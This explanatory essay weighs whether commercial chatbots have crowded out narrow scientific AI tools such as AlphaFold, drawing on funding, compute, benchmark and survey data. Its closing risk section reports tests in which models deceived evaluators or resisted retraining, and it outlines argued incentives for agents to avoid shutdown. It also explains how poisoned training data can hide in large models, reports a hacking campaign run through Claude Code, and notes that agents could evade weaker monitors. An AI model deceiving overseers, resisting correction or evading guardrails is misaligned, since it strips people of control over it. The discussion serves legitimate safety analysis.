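Meta is the clearest case of a company dropping a narrow scientific tool. Its researchers had trained a language model on protein sequences instead of text and used it to build ESMFold, which predicts protein structures faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurately. They published a free atlas of more than 600 million predicted structures. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta had dismissed the team of about a dozen people that spring. The newspaper described the dismissals as part of a shift towards commercial AI.

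The timing fits that description. In February 2023, Mark Zuckerberg set up a new group to put generative AI into Meta's products. But Meta was also cutting staff across the company. It announced 11,000 layoffs three weeks before ChatGPT came out and another 10,000 the following March, after its advertising revenue had fallen. A small team with no product would have been at risk in any year with cuts on that scale.

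Alexander Rives, who had led the team at Meta, continued the work at EvolutionaryScale, a company he founded with former colleagues. In June 2024 they announced $142 million from investors that included Amazon and Nvidia. Their new model, ESM3, had 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 15 billion for the largest model they had built at Meta. They gave less of it away than they had at Meta. Researchers could download a small version for non-commercial use, but the larger versions were available only through a paid service. In November 2025 Biohub, the research organisation that Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund, took over the company, and Rives became Biohub's head of science.

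Zuckerberg's company laid off the protein researchers, and his charity hired them back two and a half years later. In between, they had more computing power than before. The split may have reduced public access to their best model, and perhaps cost them the months they spent raising money.

### New money for science

Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026. This brought its total to $7.7 billion, after rounds of $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company's drug design engine goes beyond AlphaFold by estimating how tightly a compound will bind to a drug target, so chemists can choose which compounds to make and test. Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes simulation models that work with agents that reason about biological systems in its announcement.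 The money will also pay for clinical trials, which the company's drugs had not yet entered.

This is by far the largest sum that investors have put into anything resembling AlphaFold, and it came four years into the chatbot boom. It is still small by the standards of general AI. All three rounds together total less than Anthropic's computing bill for six months, or OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss over three months.

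Anthropic has moved towards science by building on its general model. In June 2026 it released Claude Science, a workbench in which the model searches databases, runs a laboratory's existing code and draws figures. The workbench keeps the code and conversation behind each figure so that a colleague can check where a number came from. 虎嗅网 reports that it connects to more than 60 scientific databases and specialist open models. Scientists can therefore use it to run narrow tools that other people built, which makes those tools more useful but also means Anthropic depends on others to keep building them.

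Anthropic has also hired biologists and set up a laboratory. In *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, Ellis-Taitt (2026) lists two acquisitions Anthropic made in 2026, including the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million in stock, and a drug discovery programme it announced in October. The company's head of life sciences has said it will concentrate on diseases that cause real suffering but attract little interest from drug companies. If it does, a commercial AI company will be funding research that evidence from drug markets suggests hardly anyone else has a reason to fund.

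In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences with extra training in chemistry, genomics and protein engineering. In June the company added the coding and tool-using abilities of GPT-5.5, which moved the model closer to an agent.

Specialist start-ups have raised money for many kinds of scientific AI. Chai Discovery builds models that design antibodies. Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs want AI to plan experiments and robots to carry them out. Liam Fedus, one of Periodic's founders, helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before moving to scientific AI, the opposite of the career move critics describe.

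| Project | What it is | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Narrow tools, with agents that use them | $7.7 billion by November 2026 |
| Chai Discovery | Narrow tools | About $230 million by December 2025 |
| Claude Science | General model adapted to science | Part of Anthropic |
| GPT-Rosalind | General model adapted to science | Part of OpenAI |
| Lila Sciences | Agents that run experiments | About $550 million by October 2025 |
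| Periodic Labs | Agents that run experiments | $300 million by September 2025 |

A headline about "AI for science" can refer to any row of this table, but only the first two rows contain much that resembles AlphaFold. The totals are weak evidence of what investors favour, because one company, Isomorphic, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the money shown. It belongs with the narrow tools because its simulation models do the specialised work, although its announcement also mentions agents. Classing it as an agent company would wrongly suggest that investors had almost abandoned narrow tools.

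Drug companies pay slowly, which limits how much research this market can attract. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a deal between AstraZeneca and the Chinese company CSPC worth up to $5.33 billion. AstraZeneca paid $110 million upfront, about 2% of the total, and the rest depends on results that may take ten years.

### How much computing power scientific models get

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The table pairs well-known scientific models with leading language models from the same year.

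| Year | Scientific model | Operations | Language model | Operations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | About 3 × 10²¹ | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 100 times |
| 2023 | GraphCast (weather) | At most 2 × 10²² | GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | At least 1,000 times |
| 2024 | ESM3 (proteins) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35 times |
| 2025 | Evo 2 (DNA) | About 2 × 10²⁴ | Grok 3 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 200 times |

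The figures for GPT-3, ESM3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers. Those for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are Epoch AI's estimates, which could be far off. The others are calculated from the published hardware, training time or size of each model.

The gap in training compute was already a hundredfold before ChatGPT and has shown no steady trend since. The largest scientific models have also grown. Training ESM3 took about 350 times as many operations as training AlphaFold 2. By this measure, narrow scientific tools have not declined in absolute terms.

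Nor does a small training run mean that nobody cared. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data

Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion fragments of text, which together give the 3.8 × 10²⁵ in the table. If each of the 150,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from had 300 amino acids, that is 45 million amino acids, or about 350,000 times fewer examples than Llama had. AlphaFold 2 also used large collections of protein sequences, so the true difference is smaller. With so few structures, a much bigger network would mostly memorise them. GraphCast is also limited by its data, because Google DeepMind trained it on 39 years of global weather records and more chips would not lengthen that record.

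ESM3 and Evo 2 support this explanation. Both were trained on biological sequences, which laboratories can now read cheaply and by the billion, and both took far more computing power to train than AlphaFold 2 or GraphCast. Developers of scientific AI seem to use more chips when they have enough data to train on.

Scientific tools depend on data that someone has to pay for. If companies neglect these tools, a shortage of measurements may appear long before a shortage of chips. A researcher who then says that data are the limit will be right, but won't have explained why the data are missing.

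### Public and charitable money

Governments and charities pay for some of those measurements. In 2025 the British government put £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how potential drugs attach to proteins. Its organisers hope to collect 20 times as much of this data as scientists gathered in the previous 50 years. If they come close, the project will be a cheap way to improve a narrow scientific tool.

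The American effort is broader. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, and to use it to train scientific models and build agents that test hypotheses. The order provided no money, but in December the department announced more than $320 million of investments in a shared system for computing and data, a consortium to build models, automated laboratories, and smaller research grants. So the mission covers narrow tools, adapted general models and agents, and its budget alone doesn't show how much goes to each. For comparison, Anthropic spent $320 million on computing and infrastructure about every five days in the second quarter of 2026.

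Other American public money goes explicitly to general models. In 2025 the National Science Foundation gave $75 million and Nvidia gave $77 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI that builds open language models for scientists. Commercial demand can't have directly caused the foundation's decision. Its officials seem to have concluded that scientists would benefit from a general model whose workings they can inspect.

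Charities have become important funders of narrow tools. Biohub has an operating budget of about $1 billion a year and plans to have 10,000 AI chips by 2028. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia's help and released the model, its code and its training data. These organisations can give results away without worrying about how to profit from them, but there are few of them, and each depends on a handful of rich donors.

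### A subsidy or a higher price

Chatbots probably do not literally pay for scientific AI, although supporters of the commercial race say they do. OpenAI lost more in the third quarter than it took in, so investors are subsidising its chatbots as well as its science. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, only in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet, which has kept investing in Isomorphic, still earns most of its profit from advertising.

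The argument that chatbots subsidize scientific tools indirectly is more convincing, and it holds even if chatbot companies don't care about science. Investors who have seen general AI succeed are more willing to back a company like Isomorphic. ESMFold, ESM3 and Evo 2 all borrow methods from language models, and their developers used chips that manufacturers improved mainly for bigger customers.

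The same boom raises costs for everyone else who needs chips or experienced staff. In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti that the current shortage was in memory chips, "but it'll probably be something else tomorrow". The big companies can protect themselves with long contracts. Isomorphic can too, and Hassabis says in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) that it has "very secure compute pipelines". A university group has to take what is left at the market price.

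The harm from higher chip prices depends on the size of the model. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. A training run as large as AlphaFold 2's would take about 2,000 chip-hours and cost around $6,000. Doubling the price of chips would add another $6,000, which is unlikely to stop a serious project even after dozens of failed attempts. A run the size of ESM3's would go from about $2.2 million to $4.5 million, which could easily stop a project. Expensive chips therefore mainly harm the few tools that could use more computing power, rather than the many that are short of data.

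Competition for researchers is probably the bigger problem. Companies were outbidding universities for AI researchers even before ChatGPT, and building scientific tools takes people who understand both machine learning and a science. Anthropic's $400 million purchase of Coefficient Bio gives others a reason to start companies in biological AI, but it also shows biologists who can train neural networks what their skills might be worth outside a university.

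On balance, the boom seems to have increased the total money for scientific AI, including narrow tools, but made research harder for groups without a rich backer. Both effects could reverse. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. If its customers stopped buying, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and might rent them out cheaply. Universities could then afford far more computing power, while investors could become less willing to put $5 billion into a company like Isomorphic.

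## Whether general models replace narrow scientific tools

Science loses little when researchers move from narrow scientific tools to general models if the general models can do the same work. But if each is more useful when the other is available, neglecting narrow tools also limits what general models can do for science. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely between fields.

### How scientists use both

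Google, which makes both kinds of system, is well placed to study how scientists use them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined three sources:

- *Conversations with Gemini.* They began with about 15 million anonymised interactions, removed those unrelated to work and those for education, and kept the occupations where research is concentrated. Many people in these occupations aren't scientists, so a further classifier picked out the scientific work. That left about 360,000 conversations, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).
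- *Specialised models.* They listed 2,690 AI models built for particular scientific jobs, from predicting protein structures to discovering materials, and counted how often other researchers cited them.
- *A survey.* They questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

Codreanu and colleagues matched all three sources to a classification from the MIT FutureTech group that breaks research in each subfield into separate tasks. About 42% of the scientific conversations with Gemini concerned quantitative analysis and modelling, and the next most common task was writing and presenting results. Specialised models mostly made predictions, generated data or classified things. DeepTech reports that the overlap between Gemini and specialised models shrinks quickly as the tasks become more specific, though the two seem to do the same job under broad labels such as "data analysis". A biologist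 might ask Gemini to write a statistical test and then use AlphaFold to predict a structure.

The survey also suggests that scientists use both general and specialised models. Nearly half said they used some form of AI every day, and they used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. However, Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

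Codreanu and colleagues conclude that general and specialised models are complements, but their evidence shows only that scientists rarely use one in place of the other at present. That is a weaker finding, because two tools can do different jobs without either making the other more useful, as with a microscope and a word processor. The result also depends on how finely one divides the tasks, since with narrow enough categories even two chatbots would seem to do different work.

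A stronger test would check whether scientists start using narrow tools more when they get a better general model. Google may be able to run this test, because its *Gemini for Science* offers 10,000 scientists free access to the top tier of Antigravity, a platform for agents. If more than 10,000 scientists apply and Google selects among them at random, it could compare how often the accepted and rejected applicants use AlphaFold a year later.

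Fifteen of the study's 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and the company benefits from the message that science needs both kinds of tool it makes. Juan Mateos-Garcia, one of the three who led the study, also co-wrote the earlier study that found companies' AI papers less diverse than other AI papers, a result less convenient for the industry.

The larger limitation is that the study describes the use of existing tools, while the critics' claim is about future tools comparable to AlphaFold. If every developer of specialised models stopped work tomorrow, the inventory would still contain 2,690 models, and their citations would keep rising for years. A funder may even conclude from AlphaFold's popularity that biologists already have the tools they need.

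*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a different mix of tasks among ChatGPT users. It covered more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Google's sample contains more data analysis, possibly because it includes people who reach Gemini through their own programs. In both samples, scientists mainly use general models for work that AlphaFold was not designed to do.

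### Mathematics

Narrow tools were ahead of general models in mathematics as recently as 2024. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts that two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, a general Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard.

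In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) directly compared general models with narrow tools. They split solutions from a mathematical analysis textbook into single steps. Each model had eight attempts to prove a step, or the whole exercise, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every line of a proof. The table gives the results for 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from.

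| Model | Type | Steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | General | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Prover | Specialised | 35.7% | 4.3% |

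Every general model beat every specialised one on single steps. On whole exercises, the best general models were still clearly ahead, but two of the five did worse than the best specialised prover. (Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the steps into Lean, which might have helped it a little, though Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well on them.)

The specialised provers in this test have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. When models are closer in size, specialisation helps a lot. In *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026), extra training on Lean raised the share of problems solved by 33 to 38 percentage points, and a specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat a general one four times as large. On another test, *MathAdv* (2026), Goedel-Prover-V2 came first with 21.88%, while the general model GPT-5.4 had only modest success.

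General models therefore seem to lead because companies train them on a much larger scale and newer versions have become good at Lean. A specialised prover trained with the same computing power might do better still. If so, part of the general models' lead comes from higher spending, and that part isn't evidence that the money was well spent. But a larger specialised prover would lack some useful abilities. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can tell good proofs from bad ones, the general model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% when it judged proofs one at a time, while the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 13.7%.

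General models have also settled open problems, including one about 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. Each instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no choices. Each condition specifies an answer for up to three of the choices and is met if at least one of them has its specified answer. The question is whether some set of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could do fundamentally better, because the number of steps would always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

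Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The o(n) in the title stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of choices. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, it would rise from 10 to 100 as n rose from 100 to 10,000, whereas the exponent for trying every combination is n itself. An internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a formal version exists in Lean. OpenAI's internal model reached a similar result at about the same time.

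The value of such a result is theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But mathematicians wanted to know whether the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was true, and a general model gave them the answer. In mathematics, then, a shift towards general models has probably done science little harm.

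### Protein structures and weather

The newest general models have caught up with some of the simpler narrow tools for predicting protein structure. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) adapts the chat model Qwen3-8B to predict structures by training about 700 million additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The model processes a protein twice, using the output of the first pass to improve the second, and a small final layer converts the result into atomic positions. It can then answer questions about the protein in ordinary language.

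The TM-score measures how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches the measured one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 334 single-chain proteins, RumiFold scored 0.840. SimpleFold, a specialised model with 700 million parameters, scored 0.832, and an open version of ESM3 scored 0.783. SimpleFold was slightly more accurate in the local details, and it beat RumiFold on two older sets of proteins.

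RumiFold still depends heavily on narrow tools. A specialised protein model, ESM-C, converts each amino acid into numbers before Qwen processes it, and the training data include AlphaFold's predictions as well as measured structures. The specialised models RumiFold beat are also fairly simple and, unlike AlphaFold 2, don't track how each pair of amino acids relates. So although RumiFold matches SimpleFold, it is still some way from replacing AlphaFold.

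Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained a Qwen model that passes its internal results to a ready-made component from SimpleFold, which produces the protein structure. The model does less well on long proteins and can't yet predict how several proteins fit together. Learning to fold proteins also lowered its accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. A company that sells a chatbot would have to avoid that loss before adding protein folding to its main model, and might prefer to keep a separate tool.

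Combining both abilities in one model does have advantages, however. Lu, Bau and Jin asked several models to predict what proteins do and scored the answers from 0 to 1. RumiFold scored 0.683, ahead of the specialised system GO-GPT v2 at 0.666. A similar Qwen model that had not learned to fold proteins scored 0.638, as did one that could read the internal results of a separate folding tool. Learning to fold seems to have improved RumiFold's predictions in a way that access to another tool's results did not. But on proteins with no close relative in the training data, where biologists most need help, RumiFold scored 0.508, slightly below GO-GPT v2 at 0.511.

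There is little direct evidence from weather forecasting, where general models hardly compete. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts conditions at more than a million points around the globe. A language model would have to read and write all of those values as text, which would be slow and wasteful even if it got them right. A chatbot alone would therefore be a poor substitute for a specialised model. Specialised forecasting has also kept improving. In 2025 Google released a model that produces forecasts eight times faster than before, according to Axios' *2025's AI-fueled scientific breakthroughs* (2025). The chatbot boom had therefore not ended Google's work on such tools.

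### Why the fields differ

General models do so well in mathematics partly because a computer can check their answers. A developer can let a model attempt millions of proofs, have Lean reject the bad ones, and train the model on those that pass. But checking a prediction about a new protein can require making the protein and testing it in living cells. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that fields which can test ideas entirely by computer are likely to speed up first.

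The type of data also matters, since ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Anyone can check a weather forecast a few days later, and narrow tools still make the forecasts. Proofs and programs suit language models because they are text, while structures and weather maps are sets of positions and measurements.

| Task | How to check an answer | Main data | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
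| Proving a theorem | By computer, in Lean | Text | The best general models lead |
| Predicting a protein's structure | Against a measured structure | Sequences and 3D positions | General models match some simpler narrow tools |
| Forecasting the weather | Against later measurements | Grids of numbers | Narrow tools do the work |
| Finding out what a new protein does in the body | By experiment | Scattered laboratory results | Both kinds of AI can suggest answers, but neither can settle them |

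The amount of data also matters. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. They think human judgement remains essential where data are sparse, because someone has to work out which unusual result is worth explaining. Sparse data hold back both narrow tools and general models.

### When an agent uses a narrow tool

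A general model doesn't need to predict a protein structure itself if it can use AlphaFold. Google's announcement of *Gemini for Science* describes Science Skills, a package that connects agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools. These include the AlphaFold database and AlphaGenome, a specialised model of DNA.

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a mutation is likely to stop a drug from binding to a protein. The agent looks up the protein's identifier and sends it to the AlphaFold database, which returns the predicted structure with its confidence scores. The agent then writes a short program to measure the distance between the mutated amino acid and the place where the drug binds. If they are close and the confidence scores are high, it searches for papers on similar mutations and reports what it found. The general model chooses the tool, writes the program and explains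 the result, but the predicted structure comes from AlphaFold.

In this example, the two are complements. A more capable agent brings AlphaFold to biologists who couldn't have used it before, and a more accurate AlphaFold improves the agent's answer. If nobody maintains the narrow tool, the agent will give a fluent answer based on a poor structure. An agent can also misuse a good tool, for instance by ignoring a low confidence score. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva says that agents "aren't fully reliable yet", although she expects scientists to spend more of their time directing them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading agents scored below 20% on tests that required replicating whole papers, but that figure is probably out of date.

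Lu, Bau and Jin argue that when a general model calls a separate tool, it receives only a summary of the result and loses much of what the tool worked out. Their results with protein function support this. If developers solve the problem by building protein folding into the general model, fewer scientists will need a separate tool, but someone will still have to measure structures and design the methods that the general model learns from.

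Agents may also make narrow tools harder to fund. A biologist who gets an answer from Gemini may not notice which specialised model supplied the crucial number, and may not cite it. The university group that built the tool would then have less evidence of its use to show its next funder, even though the company selling the agent collects subscription fees. This would be another case of the appropriability problem, and it could get worse as the tools become more useful.

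### More ideas than experiments

About three quarters of the scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them time, and the average saving was nearly 7 hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but checking the AI's output takes up some of it. Among those who saved time, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is about 1 hour and 45 minutes for somebody with the average saving.

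About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The most common bottleneck was physical experiments and data collection, which 24% named overall and 30% named in the physical sciences and engineering.

A longer queue of hypotheses does not necessarily mean progress, because a scientist who can get a hundred ideas from a chatbot in a minute may write down some that she would once have dismissed. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

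The backlog strengthens the case for narrow tools, because accurate specialised predictions become more valuable as general models produce more hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and could test 8 of them. General models then raise the number of ideas to 100, but the laboratory can test only 10. If one idea in ten is correct and the laboratory picks at random, it will average one discovery a month, up from 0.8. A narrow tool that predicted results well enough to double the share of correct ideas among those tested would raise the average to two. Another 100 ideas of the same quality would add nothing, because the laboratory could still test only 10.

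Cheaper experiments would also help. DeepTech reports that in July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory, the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will specify what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. The plan is to study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, at about $67 of the grant per protein. The results will also be used as training data. But James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that most experiments people can automate so far are in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder.

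### Measuring what AlphaFold changed

The value of one more narrow tool depends partly on how much AlphaFold changed biology. Codreanu and colleagues cite several economic studies of AlphaFold 2's impact, including Hill and Stein (2026) and Gans and Mohnen (2026). Counting the papers that mention AlphaFold would measure that impact poorly, because biologists would have studied many of the same proteins without it.

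A better approach is to compare proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured, for which AlphaFold's predictions added little, with similar proteins whose structures had not been measured. Suppose that after the AlphaFold database opens, papers on the first group rise from 100 a year to 110, while papers on the second rise from 100 to 130. The first increase shows roughly what would have happened without AlphaFold, so the tool accounts for about 20 of the extra papers on the second group. The comparison fails if biologists moved from the first group to the second, because then some of the 20 replaced other work.

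An economist should also count new measurements. AlphaFold's free predictions might lead biologists to run more experiments, because they know where to look, or fewer, because they think a protein no longer needs measuring. If measurements fell, AlphaFold would have reduced the supply of data that its successors need.

### Whether AI narrows science

Even a useful tool can draw scientists towards the questions it handles best. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957 of them. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations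 and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI spread across that space. The papers that used AI spread 4.63% less widely. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields. Funding priorities and the original popularity of a topic explained almost none of it. The main factor seems to have been the availability of data, since scientists used AI most where there was plenty to analyse.

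Hao and colleagues describe this as a 4.63% reduction in the topics that science studies, but their measurement shows only that papers using AI were closer together in topic. Those papers make up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. The gains for individual scientists also partly reflect who adopts AI. They persist when Hao and colleagues compare people with similar early careers, but it is hard to adjust for differences in ambition and laboratory equipment.

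The study covers research that uses AI but excludes computer science and mathematics, so it can't show whether AI researchers moved from narrow tools to chatbots. Most of its evidence comes from before ChatGPT, when scientists used older and often specialised methods such as image-recognition networks. If anything, it suggests that building additional narrow tools could also reduce the range of topics scientists study, unless someone pays for data in neglected fields. Google's survey gives similar evidence for current AI, since nearly half of the scientists said it encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most also said it had broadened their research.

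*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change after 2022 by measuring how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared in each year from 2015 to 2025, using the full text of 2.5 million papers. Papers in physics and mathematics remained as different from one another as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT, and that trend slowed slightly after 2021.

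Much of the apparent loss of variety in health and life sciences, which was sharper after 2022, came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions, which journals had increasingly made uniform. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, most of the decline disappeared.

These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, who compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, whereas Bekkerman and colleagues followed all papers over time. A small group of papers can be unusually similar without visibly changing the average. It may also be too early to see an effect in fields that depend on experiments, because a biology paper from 2025 can report work its authors planned before they had used a chatbot.

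## What the direction of research means for risk

A scientist can switch from a narrow tool to an equally good general model without harming their work, but the switch may harm everyone if the general model is more dangerous. Critics of the chatbot race usually assume it is. Some of their arguments are about generality, while others are about agency and apply to a chatbot only once a company has built an agent on it.

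### The case for bounded systems

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a detailed case for bounded systems before chatbots took off. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each perform a bounded task. Together they could do anything a single general AI could, including developing new services, but none would need to pursue a goal beyond its current task.

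He argues that stronger optimisation for one task leaves less room for unexpected abilities, because developers leave out whatever the task doesn't need. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program can't plan a route. The argument holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and if developers penalise side effects and the use of computing power. Under those conditions, a translation system gains nothing from acquiring more computers, because its task ends once the sentence is translated.

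AlphaFold fits this description well because it stops once it has returned a structure that a laboratory can check. Testing becomes much harder as the number of possible actions grows. A system with 10 possible actions has 1,000 possible three-step sequences, while one with 1,000 actions has a billion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that developers of general systems often put off deciding what a system is for and how to judge it, because it is flexible enough to sell without those decisions. They call this "generality debt", since somebody has to do the work later at a higher cost.

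*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that general models are also easier to attack. It defines a system as specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few things, however complicated it is inside. A general model needs many parameters and text from all over the web, and both help an attacker who plants malicious training data. Suppose each training example produces an update to all d of a model's parameters, and updates from legitimate examples vary by about 1 in each parameter. A typical legitimate update then lies about √d from the average, which is 10 for 100 parameters and 1,000 for a million. A filter has to accept updates that far from the average, so an attacker can hide a much larger distortion in the bigger model. Long prompts also give users more room to get around a model's safeguards.

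El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend building large systems from specialised modules and giving each module only the access it needs. For example, a model that summarises documents doesn't need access to the internet or the keyboard. If someone takes control of it, the damage is limited to what it can access.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also present evidence against their own view. A statistician who estimates three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error by pooling the data, a result called Stein's paradox. A general model may therefore make fewer mistakes, which would make it safer in that respect. Some specialised tasks are also very hard to specify, and a narrow objective can be a bad one. A recommendation algorithm does one thing, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it a threat to democracy if it amplifies hate speech to people who act on it. Drexler gives the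 similar example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it partly to make conversations last as long as possible.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says he thinks the great danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build very capable systems that don't combine all three, which he calls Tool AI. His argument therefore supports AlphaFold, but it also permits a general chatbot that only answers questions.

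Aguirre expects developers to lose control of at least some systems that combine all three properties. Almost any ambitious goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He would worry even about perfectly obedient systems, because rival states might go to war over them, and managers trying to keep up with competitors who used them would end up approving decisions they no longer understood. He points to tests in which current models deceived evaluators or resisted retraining. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but researchers often design them to provoke it, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

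Misuse of general agents is better documented. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

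This supports the case for bounded systems, because a protein model can't break into a company's network, whereas an agent that repairs software already has many of the necessary skills. But the centre also said that the attacks were familiar ones made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So far, general agents have mainly increased an existing kind of harm, which is weak evidence for the loss of control that Aguirre fears.

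### General knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, wants to build AI that is general but has no agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals are all necessary for dangerous agency. Removing any one of them should prevent most ways of losing control of AI. A narrow tool's intelligence is limited to one subject. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would know about every subject, but it would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

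It would have two parts. One proposes theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions:

P(answer given question) = sum over theories of P(theory given data) × P(answer given question and theory)

The system favours short theories that fit the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

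Averaging over theories matters for safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. Under one, a proposed experiment is harmless, and under the other it has a 40% chance of causing serious harm. Scientist AI would output a 20% risk. An ordinary neural network might use only the first theory and output no risk at all, because its training doesn't require it to account for both.

Scientists could use such a system to choose between hypotheses or design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the harm from an agent's next action and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could evade it. A narrow tool could hardly do this, since an agent's plans may involve almost any subject.

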